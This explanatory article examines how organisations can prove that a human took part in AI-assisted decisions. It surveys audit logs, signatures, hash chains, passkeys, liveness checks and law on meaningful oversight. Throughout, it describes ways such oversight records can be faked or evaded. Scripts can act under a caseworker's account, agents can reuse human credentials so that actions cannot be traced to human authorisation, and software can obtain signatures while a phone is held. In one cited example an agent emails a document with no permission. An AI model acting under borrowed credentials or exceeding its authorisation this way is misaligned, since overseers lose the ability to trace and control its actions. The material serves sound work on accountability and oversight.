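# Proof of human involvement in AI-assisted decisions

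## What a proof of human involvement is meant to show

A proof of human involvement is a record offered as evidence that a person took part in or agreed to an AI-assisted decision. A decision about a person or an action is AI-assisted if an AI system supplied a score, recommendation or draft for it, or carried it out. The record may be cryptographic, such as a signed receipt for an approval or a test that a living person is at the device, or institutional, such as a sworn statement or an auditor's report. Most of the cryptographic schemes are individual drafts, preprints or vendor products, and publication is not evidence that anyone uses them.

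Suppose a woman applies for a disability payment, and an AI system reads her application and recommends refusing it. A caseworker opens the case, sees the recommendation and presses "approve", which confirms the refusal. Some weeks after receiving a letter, the claimant asks the agency to prove that a person decided her claim. The agency has a database row with the case number, the recommendation, the word "approve", the caseworker's user name and a time.

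This case is fictional, but British officials work under a similar arrangement. According to The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits*, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has since 2020 run more than 780,000 claims for a health-related benefit through a tool that matches the condition a claimant types in against a central list. A human agent then reviews the case and makes the final decision. In its own risk assessment, the department raised the possibility that the tool would make that decision less meaningful, and it responded by training staff to check the result. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* describes a newer trial in which a machine-learning model selects claims for review. A spokesperson promised that a member of staff will always make the decisions. The promise may well be true, but it gives a claimant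 no evidence she can inspect about her own case.

### Why a log is not enough

The agency's row shows that an account acted, but not whether a person did, because software can use an account too. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that if an agent (an AI program that takes actions, such as sending emails or making payments) works with a person's credential, every later log contains the same entry as if that person had acted. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes this as common. If somebody at the agency had written a script that logged in as the caseworker and approved two hundred refusals in an afternoon, the row for case 4471 could look exactly as it does now.

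Fisher and McCormack (2026) argue in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* that electronic signatures, click-through agreements and platform accounts were all designed on the assumption that a person would be using them, at human speed. They cite researchers at ETH Zurich whose AI models solved Google's reCAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out, 100% of the time.

When a job passes through several agents, the link to the human's approval can be lost even if every credential is valid. This can happen when one agent hands the job to a second, which then summarises it for a third. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for the resulting calls, which pass every formal check but cannot be traced to a task that a human authorised. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treated the problem as open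 in February 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to bind an agent's actions to human authorisation.

An agency can benefit from saying that a human decided, because the claim is easy to make and reassures people. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, named this habit after greenwashing. The claim can also shift blame. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on AI agents in smaller companies, warns against turning employees into "liability buffers" for badly designed systems, where they are formally responsible but have no power in practice. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for much the same arrangement, in which a reviewer is formally present but can't in practice exercise independent judgment.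 The agency's word is therefore not enough, because declaring that oversight exists does not prove that anyone oversaw anything, a point *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes more formally.

Suspicious claimants want proof of human involvement, and conscientious caseworkers have reason to want it too. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) cites the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe, who noted that English law may need a way for officials to show that they did not simply adopt a system's output.

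### The reviewer and the affected person

The benefit case involves two people whose roles proposals often conflate. The caseworker is the reviewer, whose job is to check or approve what the AI system proposes. The claimant is the affected person, because the decision is about her and the agency uses her data. Neither person's involvement is evidence of the other's. The claimant may have ticked a box on the form allowing automated processing even if nobody read her file, and a caseworker can spend an hour on the file without getting her agreement to anything.

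AT1C's *The Human Authorisation Layer for AI*, which describes an early-stage protocol, mixes consent with oversight. It proposes a "universal consent layer" in which a user taps to approve each action and a signed receipt records the approval, and it offers the same receipt as evidence of human oversight of high-risk AI. This nearly works for a traveller whose own agent is about to book a flight, because the traveller is the principal (the human on whose authority an agent acts), the approver and the person affected by the booking. In a welfare office these are different people, so the caseworker's tap would produce a receipt from a consent layer for a decision the claimant never consented to. The Human Channel's *The Trust Stack* at least gives consent and oversight separate layers, though within one scheme that starts every interaction from explicit permission.

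According to Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, academic writing on human oversight usually focuses on whether the professional who operates the system, such as a judge, physician or caseworker, exercises sound judgment. Ji would also ask whether the person subject to that judgment has any room to understand, question and reshape it. Even a perfect proof about the professional would not answer that question.

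### Signals and layers

Proposers often describe their work in terms of signals and layers. A human signal is data offered as evidence that a live human, rather than software, performed an act. A consent layer is shared infrastructure that records, transmits and enforces what a person has agreed to. A memory layer is a lasting store of past interactions, preferences, permissions or decisions for use in later decisions. "Context layer" can mean either a record of the circumstances of a decision or a store of a person's preferences.

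Nobody has standardised these words, and usage varies. Brezun (2026), in *Human Continuity for HTTP*, a draft from the company Tools for Humanity, uses "signal" for evidence that the same unique human keeps returning to a website, not evidence that a human is there now. AT1C uses "consent" to mean approval of an agent's action. The Human Channel's *Consent Layer Specification* uses it to mean permission to start or continue an interaction, while *The Consent Layer for AI*, by The Human Channel's founder, Jewett, starts from the complaint that companies trained their models on people's work without asking. ZeroSentinel, a product described in Biometric Update's *A standards-aligned cryptographic human-authorization layer for agentic AI*, addresses roughly the same question as AT1C, whether a human authorised a specific action, but its label doesn't include the word "consent".

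The term "context" is even more ambiguous. In *The Missing Growth Lever*, a post for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Deville uses it to mean whom the AI is working for. In *Robust AI Personalization Controls* (2025), Shah, South and colleagues propose a Human Context Protocol, in which it means preferences that a person carries from one AI system to another. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* defines personal memory as a user-governed layer of context, which merges the two terms. *Memory Projection Records* (2026), an individual's draft, separates them on the ground that a format for stored memories and a record of what context a system delivered serve different purposes. The distinction matters in case 4471 because the claimant might need a record of what was on the caseworker's screen, but would have no use for a store of the caseworker's preferences.

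### What a record might claim

It helps to set the labels aside and ask what a given record is supposed to establish. From weakest to strongest, the candidates are:

1. **A human exists.** A real, distinct person stands behind the account.
2. **A human was present.** A living person was at the device at the time of the press.
3. **The human approved this action**, meaning the refusal of case 4471 and not something else.
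4. **The human had the relevant information**, including the medical evidence.
5. **The human used judgment.** The caseworker weighed the evidence and could have come out the other way.

None of these follows from the one above it. For example, a verified employee still exists when she is on leave and making no decisions. Brezun's draft gives each human a single handle at a website across all their accounts, devices and agents. An agent that acts while its owner sleeps would carry the same handle, which is correct because the draft is about uniqueness.

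Presence doesn't give approval either. The caseworker may have touched the fingerprint reader only to unlock her computer. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through a constructed example that is subtler. A firm states that a person approves every external email. Its agent sends a document to a press address after a confirmation in the agent's own chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions holds none that covers this email. All the record supports, Zhao concludes, is that the interface logged a confirmation under the user's account. The firm's policy asked for more, a prior permission that names the recipient and the exact attachment. (The policy also lets a person approve a batch in advance, so someone can approve an action without being present when it happens.)

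Even if the caseworker did approve the refusal of case 4471 by number, her screen may have shown a risk score and a button, with the doctor's letter two menus away. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, would have the record of a human decision include the information presented, the approver's identity and authority, the time and any changes. That would help, but a record that the letter was presented doesn't show that she read it, and Zhao notes that neither a confirmation nor a formal permission shows what the person understood. Authority and time raise a similar difficulty. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that whether a person could intervene depends on whether they had the power to override the decision and a usable window in which to do it, and that an ordinary log of actions records neither.

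Judgment is the hardest thing to prove. A caseworker with the whole file and plenty of time can still press "approve" because the system recommended it. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Disagreement leaves better evidence of human review than agreement does. The first version of the DWP's matching tool was right only 35% of the time and left agents to correct the other 65%, and each correction was some evidence that a person had looked. The current version is right 87% of the time, so agents have fewer errors to correct. When an agent agrees with the tool, the record alone can't show whether the agent checked carefully or approved by reflex. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* lists rejection rates and time spent among the things to verify, but warns that a high correction rate isn't necessarily good oversight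 and calls for qualitative review of cases alongside the numbers.

The affected person's consent doesn't belong on this list, because it doesn't establish whether a human was involved. The claimant could have agreed to automated processing of a claim that no human opened, or she could have refused and had her file read carefully by a caseworker who used the AI system anyway.

### The cryptographic tools

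Most of the cryptographic proposals rely on the same few tools, including hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Someone makes a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

Let the record read "refuse 4471". For the hash, number the letters from a = 1 to z = 26, add them to the digits, and keep the remainder after dividing by 33. The letters come to 74 and the digits to 16, which makes 90, and the remainder is 24. The caseworker's secret key is 7. To sign, her device raises the hash to the 7th power and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

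24⁷ mod 33 = 18

The agency sends out the record with its signature, 18. The public key, which anyone may know, is the pair of numbers 3 and 33. The claimant's lawyer computes the hash from the record and gets 24. Then he raises the signature to the 3rd power, which gives 5832, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 24. The remainder matches the hash, so the signature fits the record. If somebody changes the record to "award 4471", its hash becomes 30 and the check fails.

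This is a miniature version of the RSA signature scheme, and it is not secure. Anyone can work out the 7 from the 3 and the 33, and "refuse 4417" has the same toy hash. With a real hash function, finding two records that share a hash is infeasible. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for securing what AI agents do, requires RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits or one of two modern alternatives. Its receipts also hold more than a verb and a number, including the action's parameters, the human principal and, where someone approved the action, the approver's identity and the time. Software has to put all this into a fixed format before hashing, because a stray space would change the hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) gives the JSON Canonicalization Scheme as an example.

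The lawyer has learned only that the key signed the record. Fisher and McCormack, writing about blockchains, point out that such a proof can't connect a key to, for example, Jane Smith, the finance chief of a particular company. An issuer (here the agency) has to vouch for that. Keeping the key inside a protected chip in a phone or laptop narrows the gap somewhat, because a thief can't copy it to another machine. Software on the same device may still be able to trigger a signature from the chip, though. Remy Wehrung, a cryptographer commenting in June 2026 under the forum post *Article 50 Needs a Verifiable “Who”* (2026), concedes that a signature alone doesn't rule out a bot, and suggests tying each signature to a physical gesture on a biometric device.

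Whoever controls a device can usually set its clock, so an independent authority can timestamp the record instead. The authority adds the time to the record's hash and signs the two together, commonly under a standard called RFC 3161. This timestamp shows that the record existed by that time, but not when the events in it took place.

An append-only log is a record to which people can add entries but from which they can't alter or remove any without detection. In *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for signed mandates that limit what an agent may do, each entry carries a hash that also covers the hash before it, roughly

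hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where H is the hash function, rᵢ is the new entry and ‖ means joining the two end to end. If the agency later turns the refusal of case 4471 into an award, the hash changes there and in every entry after it. The agency could of course recompute the whole chain, so *Mandato* also provides for regular checkpoints, each a single hash that summarises a batch of entries, with a seal and a timestamp.

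According to *Mandato*, an auditor can then verify completeness as well as integrity without trusting the operator. That seems too strong if completeness means that the log contains every event. Zhao proves that an action that was never logged changes neither the signed entries nor their checkpoint. Zhao also reports a preprint experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log that the agent software kept of itself flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

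False entries pass format checks just as easily. Brandes made 164 variants of three invented decision records, put a single defect in each variant, and ran them through a validator. The validator rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted the rest. If the entry for case 4471 stated that the caseworker had considered the medical evidence, it would pass whether or not she had opened the letter.

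## When the law says a human was involved

Laws treat human involvement in two opposite ways. The EU's data protection law, its British successor and California's privacy rules protect people from decisions in which no human took a real part, so an organisation that can show that a human took part avoids some obligations. The EU's AI Act and a Californian law on health insurance require organisations to involve a human, and an organisation that can't show that it did is in breach.

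### Laws that apply when no human decides

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), which represents the Austrian Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describes this as a general ban with exceptions. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person still has the right to obtain human intervention, to give their view and to contest the decision.

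Refusing a disability payment has legal effects, so whether Article 22 applies depends largely on whether the decision was "solely" automated. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), warned in its 2018 guidelines that organisations can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If staff routinely apply a system's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated, even though on a literal reading one press of a button by a caseworker would take it outside Article 22. The EDPB still holds this position, according to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's briefing, and wants a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the outcome. Under the 2018 guidelines, the reviewer should also consider all the relevant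 data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every instance. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A different ruling would have left a gap in the law, because the bank did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

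For case 4471, the ruling suggests examining the recommendation as well as the caseworker's button press. If caseworkers follow nearly every recommendation to refuse, the recommendation may itself count as the decision. But the Court set no numerical threshold for "strongly". The claimant would also need figures for the whole office, which the row for her own case doesn't contain.

Article 22 is still in its original form, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to loosen it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects to the proposed reframing of the exception for contracts. If necessity depends on how a company designed its service, a company could justify automation simply by building a business that relies on it. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a campaign group, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early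 compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the date on the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations between the institutions can start only once the European Parliament has settled its own position.

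In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act lifts much of the old ban, so an organisation may automate most significant decisions if it tells the person, lets her make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention when she asks for it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as the medical records in a disability claim. A British agency may still be able to automate these decisions, because one exception covers decisions that the law authorises in the substantial public interest, and the Social Security Act 1998 already lets a computer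 take benefit decisions.

The British Act doesn't specify what the human must be able to do. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, had already addressed this in its guidance on AI. Under that guidance, a reviewer must have real influence on the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and must weigh the recommendation together with other factors. The ICO also warned that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

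California's definition is the closest to a checklist. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part that governs it. Those provisions cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a human must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human's decision, but the agency dropped that wording. An employer whose manager meets all three conditions therefore owes job applicants neither the notice nor the opt-out that the rules would otherwise require. (The rules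 bind businesses, so a welfare agency would be outside them anyway.)

### Laws that demand a human

The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for benefits. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

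In the preprint *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, compliance consultant Bauer (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that a human be present. According to Bauer, the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification similarly state that adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't in fact overturn its output.

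These duties don't apply yet. The EU has postponed them from 2 August 2026, the date many guides still give. The Omnibus package has an AI part and a GDPR part, and only the AI part is law. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that EU legislators adopted the AI part on 29 June 2026. That part came into force on 27 July. Bauer gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under Annex I, such as machinery.

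California has had a stricter rule for health insurance since January 2025. A statute known as SB 1120 bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, and must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The prohibition covers only decisions against the patient, so it does not stop a tool from approving care by itself. A benefits agency under a similar rule could let its AI system award claims but would need a qualified person to refuse one.

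These texts support a working definition in which human involvement is meaningful if the person has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. Almost all of them mention authority and competence, and the two Californian laws are the most explicit about information. DLA Piper lists time among the things a reviewer must have, but none of these laws sets a minimum time per case, so a caseworker with full authority and a complete file may have only ninety seconds to review it.

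The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, uses a more demanding definition. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which expressly offers no legal interpretation, defines oversight as meaningful only if it improves the quality of the system's decisions. An office could measure that over a year by comparing reviewed decisions with unreviewed ones. The definition is hard to apply to case 4471 alone, because a caseworker who reads everything and rightly agrees with the system leaves the decision unchanged.

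### What somebody has to write down

The legal texts are much more specific about the reviewer than about evidence of the review.

| Law | Record it requires | What that would show about a review |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | None for each review; the 2018 guidelines ask organisations to record the degree and stage of human involvement in their impact assessments | How the office planned its reviews |
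| UK Act of 2025 | None for each review; ICO guidance asks organisations to record requests for human intervention and whether the decision changed | How often a challenge succeeded |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic event logs, which providers and deployers must each keep for at least six months where they control them | What the system did and when, but usually not who checked it |
| California's privacy rules | A risk assessment for using the technology in significant decisions | Possibly nothing, because a tool with a qualifying human falls outside the definition |
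| California's SB 1120 | Written clinical reasons for a denial; the notice to the treating provider must name the professional responsible | Who answers for the denial, and on what stated grounds |

The GDPR has a general rule that an organisation must be able to demonstrate its compliance. An agency with no evidence of human review is therefore in a weak position, but the law lets it decide what records to keep.

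Article 12 is the part of the AI Act closest to a requirement for proof of human involvement, but for most systems it doesn't require the log to show that anyone was involved. It requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that someone can later spot risks and monitor how the system operates. The Act sets minimum contents for the log only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police list, and these include the identity of the people who verified the result. A benefits system could therefore meet Article 12 with a log that never mentions a caseworker. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short for a claimant whose appeal takes a year, unless another law requires the agency to keep them longer.

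Attempts to turn Article 14 into an audit run into the same problem. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the Act's requirements down into checks that an assessor could carry out. It lists seven for human oversight, including confirming that an operator can take control at any time and that tamper-evident logs record the system's actions. It classes all seven as controls, which check procedures and safeguards. It lists several tests, which measure performance empirically, for robustness but none for human oversight. An assessor could therefore complete all seven checks without ever observing a caseworker overrule a wrong recommendation.

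The EDPS has since published a more demanding checklist. According to DLA Piper, it covers decision logs, override rates, error-detection rates and the outcomes of appeals. DLA Piper also advises companies to record the reasons for each override. The checklist is for EU institutions, so a national benefits agency may use parts of it but doesn't have to.

### Constitutive and corrective involvement

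The GDPR and the AI Act seem to require different things from a human. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes the difference by what would happen if the human did nothing. Involvement is constitutive if the process can't produce a decision without the person's contribution. It is corrective if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux compare the two roles to a gate and a switch. People use the usual terms, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", so loosely that both can describe the same caseworker.

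Suppose the agency can't send a refusal letter until a caseworker presses "approve". Her involvement is constitutive, and Baum and Laux say explicitly that a mandatory sign-off counts as constitutive however routine it is. Even if she approves case 4471 in two seconds without opening it, she is a necessary cause of the refusal.

Now suppose the agency changes the software so that refusals go out after five working days unless a caseworker stops them. The caseworker's involvement is now corrective, and the letter goes out even if she is on leave that week. The agency might instead have an auditor check a sample of last month's refusals. This is also corrective, but it comes too late for the claimant and can only improve how the system treats later applicants. An auditor who checks the batch before the letters are sent could still save the claim, so Baum and Laux group that arrangement with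 live monitoring despite the delay.

Baum and Laux argue that the sign-off may protect the claimant less than a trained supervisor would, even though nothing happens without it. A caseworker who must click on every case can become a component of the process, while a supervisor with five days and the power to stop a letter may catch more mistakes. On their account, human oversight under Article 14 is a corrective role, and the overseer must be prepared for the task and able to reduce the risks substantially. The caseworker could also be the overseer, but she would then be checking a process that she runs, so they suggest having somebody independent look for patterns across the office.

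Their reading of the two laws is a little too neat. They argue that Article 22, as worded, requires only that a human was in the decision chain, and that a perfunctory gate can satisfy it. That may be fair to the wording, but such a gate would not be enough under the 2018 guidelines. The AI Act doesn't fit their reading perfectly either. Article 14, which covers oversight, also includes a gate, because it provides that, with some exceptions, nobody may act on a remote biometric identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

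The distinction is more useful for working out what evidence each claim needs. A claim of constitutive involvement covers every possible run of the process. A signed receipt for case 4471 may show that someone approved it, but not that the letter would have stayed in the queue without that approval. To establish that, an inspector would have to examine the software's permissions or try to send a refusal without approval. If the script that logs in as the caseworker works, the process requires a press from her account but not from her, so her involvement was never constitutive.

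Evidence of corrective involvement has a different gap. A supervisor who stops a letter becomes a necessary cause of what happens next, and there will normally be a record of her intervention. But if she lets the letter go, the log is as ambiguous as any other record of someone agreeing with the system. The agency can at least prove that she had the power to intervene, perhaps by planting an incorrect refusal and seeing whether she stops it.

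### The incentive to claim a human

Laws that apply only when no human decides create an awkward incentive. For Article 22, the argument runs as follows:

1. Article 22 protects a person only if the decision was solely automated.
2. The protection costs the organisation something, since it needs one of the listed exceptions and may have to arrange human intervention and hear challenges.
3. If a human took part in the decision, the protection falls away.
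4. Stating that a human took part is cheap, real review is expensive, and the organisation holds most of the evidence.
5. The organisation therefore gains by stating that a human took part, whether or not anyone reviewed the case.

Reviewing two hundred refusals takes more than 33 hours at ten minutes each, but less than seven minutes at two seconds each. If nobody challenges the agency's statement that a human was involved, the agency gets the same legal benefit either way, and claimants whose files nobody read lose the right to request human review on the ground that no human was involved.

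The third premise is the most open to challenge. Regulators read the law as removing the protection only when a human is meaningfully involved, not merely present. On that reading, the argument shows that organisations have a motive to exaggerate human involvement, and regulators and courts can respond by checking what the human actually did.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said members of its risk team had reviewed the cases first, and the district court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic, and it treated the deactivations as solely automated decisions.

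The case is good evidence against the claim that any human involvement is enough, but it is less reassuring about how often anyone will check. The drivers had to go to court twice, and the two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same company's review process. A claimant told by letter that an officer decided her case has little reason to doubt it. In Britain, Article 22D also lets ministers declare in advance, by regulation, that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. If they declared that a caseworker's sign-off was enough, a court would have much less room to question whether the caseworker had really made the decision.

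One way to weaken the incentive is to presume that a process is automated when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The EDPS suggests that organisations do this and apply effective oversight. It gives the example of police in Durham, England, who from 2017 used a tool to estimate the risk that suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool. Under such a presumption, an agency would have to produce evidence of human review before it could benefit from claiming that review took place. Uber lost because it lacked such evidence, so an organisation that does review its cases has a legal reason to keep evidence that it does.

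Bauer's remedy is to make the claim expensive by having companies that sell AI-produced work with human backup promise to pay the client if the work fails. Suppose the job is worth €10,000 and the client has an even chance of proving the failure. The promised payment must then be at least €20,000, because the client will collect only half the time. A court that enforces no more than the actual loss would cut it to €10,000, too little to distinguish an honest seller from a dishonest one. Some legal systems enforce larger sums to protect a legitimate interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has recognised human backup as such an interest. The remedy would also do little for the woman in case 4471, who has no contract with the company that supplied the system.

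## Proof that a live human was present

The agency in case 4471 could remove one suspicion about its database row by proving that a person was at the caseworker's device when the approval was entered. Vendors offer "human signals" for this purpose, but the term covers evidence of four different facts. A signal may show that someone touched the device, that a living person was there, that this person is distinct from everyone else enrolled in some scheme, or that the person is a named individual, such as the caseworker whose account it is.

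These facts come apart easily. A colleague who borrows the caseworker's phone, for example, is alive but isn't her.

### What a passkey records

W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), usually called WebAuthn, is the standard behind the passkeys that many websites now offer instead of passwords. When the caseworker signs in, the agency's server sends her device a random challenge. The device, or a security key plugged into it, prompts her for "a biometric or other authorization gesture". It then signs the challenge along with a short block of data about the event, and the server checks the signature with the public key it stored when she registered.

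The block includes a byte of flags, which are single bits that the device sets to 0 or 1. The user-presence flag is 1 if someone made a simple gesture, typically a touch. The user-verification flag is 1 if the device also checked a PIN, a fingerprint or a face. The first flag adds 1 to the byte's value and the second adds 4, so if all other flags are 0, a value of 1 means a touch alone and 5 means a touch with verification.

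Even a 5, which means both flags are set, doesn't prove that the key's owner was present, because a PIN works for anyone who knows it. By default, a website requests verification but doesn't require it, so an agency that wants the second flag has to make verification mandatory. W3C also allows the component that holds the key to be software on an ordinary computer, and such software could set both flags with nobody in the room. An employer can guard against this by issuing its own security keys and requiring an attestation at registration, a signed statement about what the component is and where it came from.

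The standard's introduction describes the signed response as proving "the presence and consent of the user who registered" the passkey. That is true only if nobody else can operate the device, and only for the moment of signing in. If the caseworker touches her key at nine and leaves for a meeting, a script running in her session can approve refusals all morning without another touch.

### Signing a file while someone holds the phone

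Gharib, Burns and Zizi (2026), in *A-Tag*, try to close this gap by checking for a living person immediately before each signature. All three work for Aerendir Mobile, a Californian company, and they have built a prototype for Android phones and iPhones. It works as follows:

1. During setup, a protected part of the phone's hardware creates a key pair, and the app registers the public key with the A-Tag server.
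2. When someone wants to tag a file, the app computes the file's hash.
3. The app refuses if it has already had ten requests that minute. Otherwise it reads the phone's motion sensors for one second.
4. If the software classifies the movement as human, the hardware signs the hash together with an identifier for the app, a presence flag and a counter.
5. Anyone who later has the file and the tag can recompute the hash, ask the server for the public key and its current status, and check the signature.

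The whole process takes between 1.1 and 1.4 seconds, including the one second spent reading the sensors.

The liveness check comes from a companion paper, *A-Live* (Gharib, Burns and Zizi, 2026). It relies on the fact that a living hand is never quite still. The phone's accelerometer and gyroscope pick up a combination of deliberate movement, tiny involuntary movements from the nerves and muscles, and noise. Without trying to separate these, the software computes about fifty measures of the combined signal, such as how irregular it is and how its energy is spread across frequencies up to 45 Hz. About a hundred small decision trees turn these measures into a score, and the phone counts as hand-held if the score reaches a fixed threshold. On the measures the developers plot, a hand produces more varied and less regular movement than a table or a motor does.

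The claimant's lawyer can't repeat this check, because the tag contains no motion data. He can establish that a registered key signed the file, but he has to trust that the app ran the liveness check first, because the app enforces that order rather than the protected hardware. Gharib and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the app or fed it false sensor readings. Their main security theorem covers only signature forgery, and the reliability of the liveness check is a separate assumption.

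A-Tag's abstract also describes the tag as proof that the action "was triggered by a live human", which seems too strong. The liveness check is passive, so the person doesn't have to do anything, and the published procedure never asks her to confirm the file. Suppose the caseworker is reading the news on her phone while other software on it submits refusals for tagging. Her hand would satisfy the sensors every time, so at ten requests a minute, all two hundred refusals would have valid tags in twenty minutes.

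### What the error rates imply

A-Tag cites a false-acceptance rate of 0.00015 for its liveness check over 61,000 attempts on Android, and no false acceptances in 40,000 attempts on iOS. A false acceptance is a non-human attempt that the software classifies as human. The Android figure comes from nine of them:

9 / 61,000 ≈ 0.00015

At that rate, a million automated attempts would produce about 150 false tags. Because the estimate is based on only nine errors, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 70 to 280 per million. This range also assumes that the errors are independent. The developers ran 1,000 sessions on each of 61 Android models but report the nine errors only as a total. If all nine came from one model, that model's rate would be 0.9%, or 9,000 per million.

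The limit of ten requests a minute slows an attacker down. A million attempts would take one phone 69 days, though a thousand phones would need only 100 minutes. A single unattended phone, trying constantly, would obtain about two false tags a day. Tagging all two hundred refusals this way would take about three months, so a dishonest office would get the tags much faster by having somebody hold the phone.

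The share of tags that are false depends on both this rate and how many attempts are automated. Suppose there are a million automated attempts and a thousand human ones. About 150 of the automated attempts would succeed. The check wrongly rejected 13 of 3,000 human attempts on Android, or 0.43%, so about 996 of the human attempts would succeed. Roughly one tag in eight would be false.

Zero errors in 40,000 attempts doesn't establish an error rate of zero. To find the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well, let p be the true rate and ask when a run without errors would have only a 5% chance:

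(1 − p)^40,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / 40,000 = 0.000075

The result is therefore compatible with up to 75 false tags per million attempts on iOS. It does suggest that iOS did better than Android in this test. If the two had the same error rate, all nine errors would occur on Android only about 1% of the time, again assuming independence.

How the developers produced the attempts matters more than this arithmetic. Gharib and colleagues ran automated scripts on phones in commercial device farms, which rent out remote access to real handsets. These trials mostly show how often the software mistakes a phone that nobody is holding for one in a hand. The developers acknowledge that a device farm doesn't capture motion that an attacker controls, so they built a rig that shook a phone with electric motors, some carrying off-centre weights. They report that every attack failed but don't say how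 many they tried. Thirty failures in a row would be compatible with a success rate of about 10%. They also don't describe recording a real hand's tremor and playing it back through a machine, which a determined attacker would obviously try.

Aerendir tested its own product. The exact method for computing the fifty measures is proprietary, although the company offers a public demonstration. The same three people wrote A-Tag and the paper the error rates come from, but a reader could easily miss this because A-Tag's reference list gives that paper as an anonymous preprint under review.

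### Telling one person from many

A liveness check can't distinguish fifty people with a phone each from one person who picks up fifty phones in turn. To address this, *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential showing that its holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer, without revealing who the holder is. The paper builds on anonymous credentials, which cryptographers first proposed in the 1980s, and on later "proof-of-personhood" schemes.

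The holder first enrols with an issuer, such as a government. Enrolment relies on an offline step, such as visiting an office or getting a passport, because AI systems can't convincingly pass as people in the physical world. The issuer then gives her a credential, which she stores on her device. When a website asks for proof, she shows that she holds a valid credential without revealing the credential itself, and she uses a different pseudonym at each site. Neither the issuer nor the websites should be able to link these pseudonyms, even if they pool their records.

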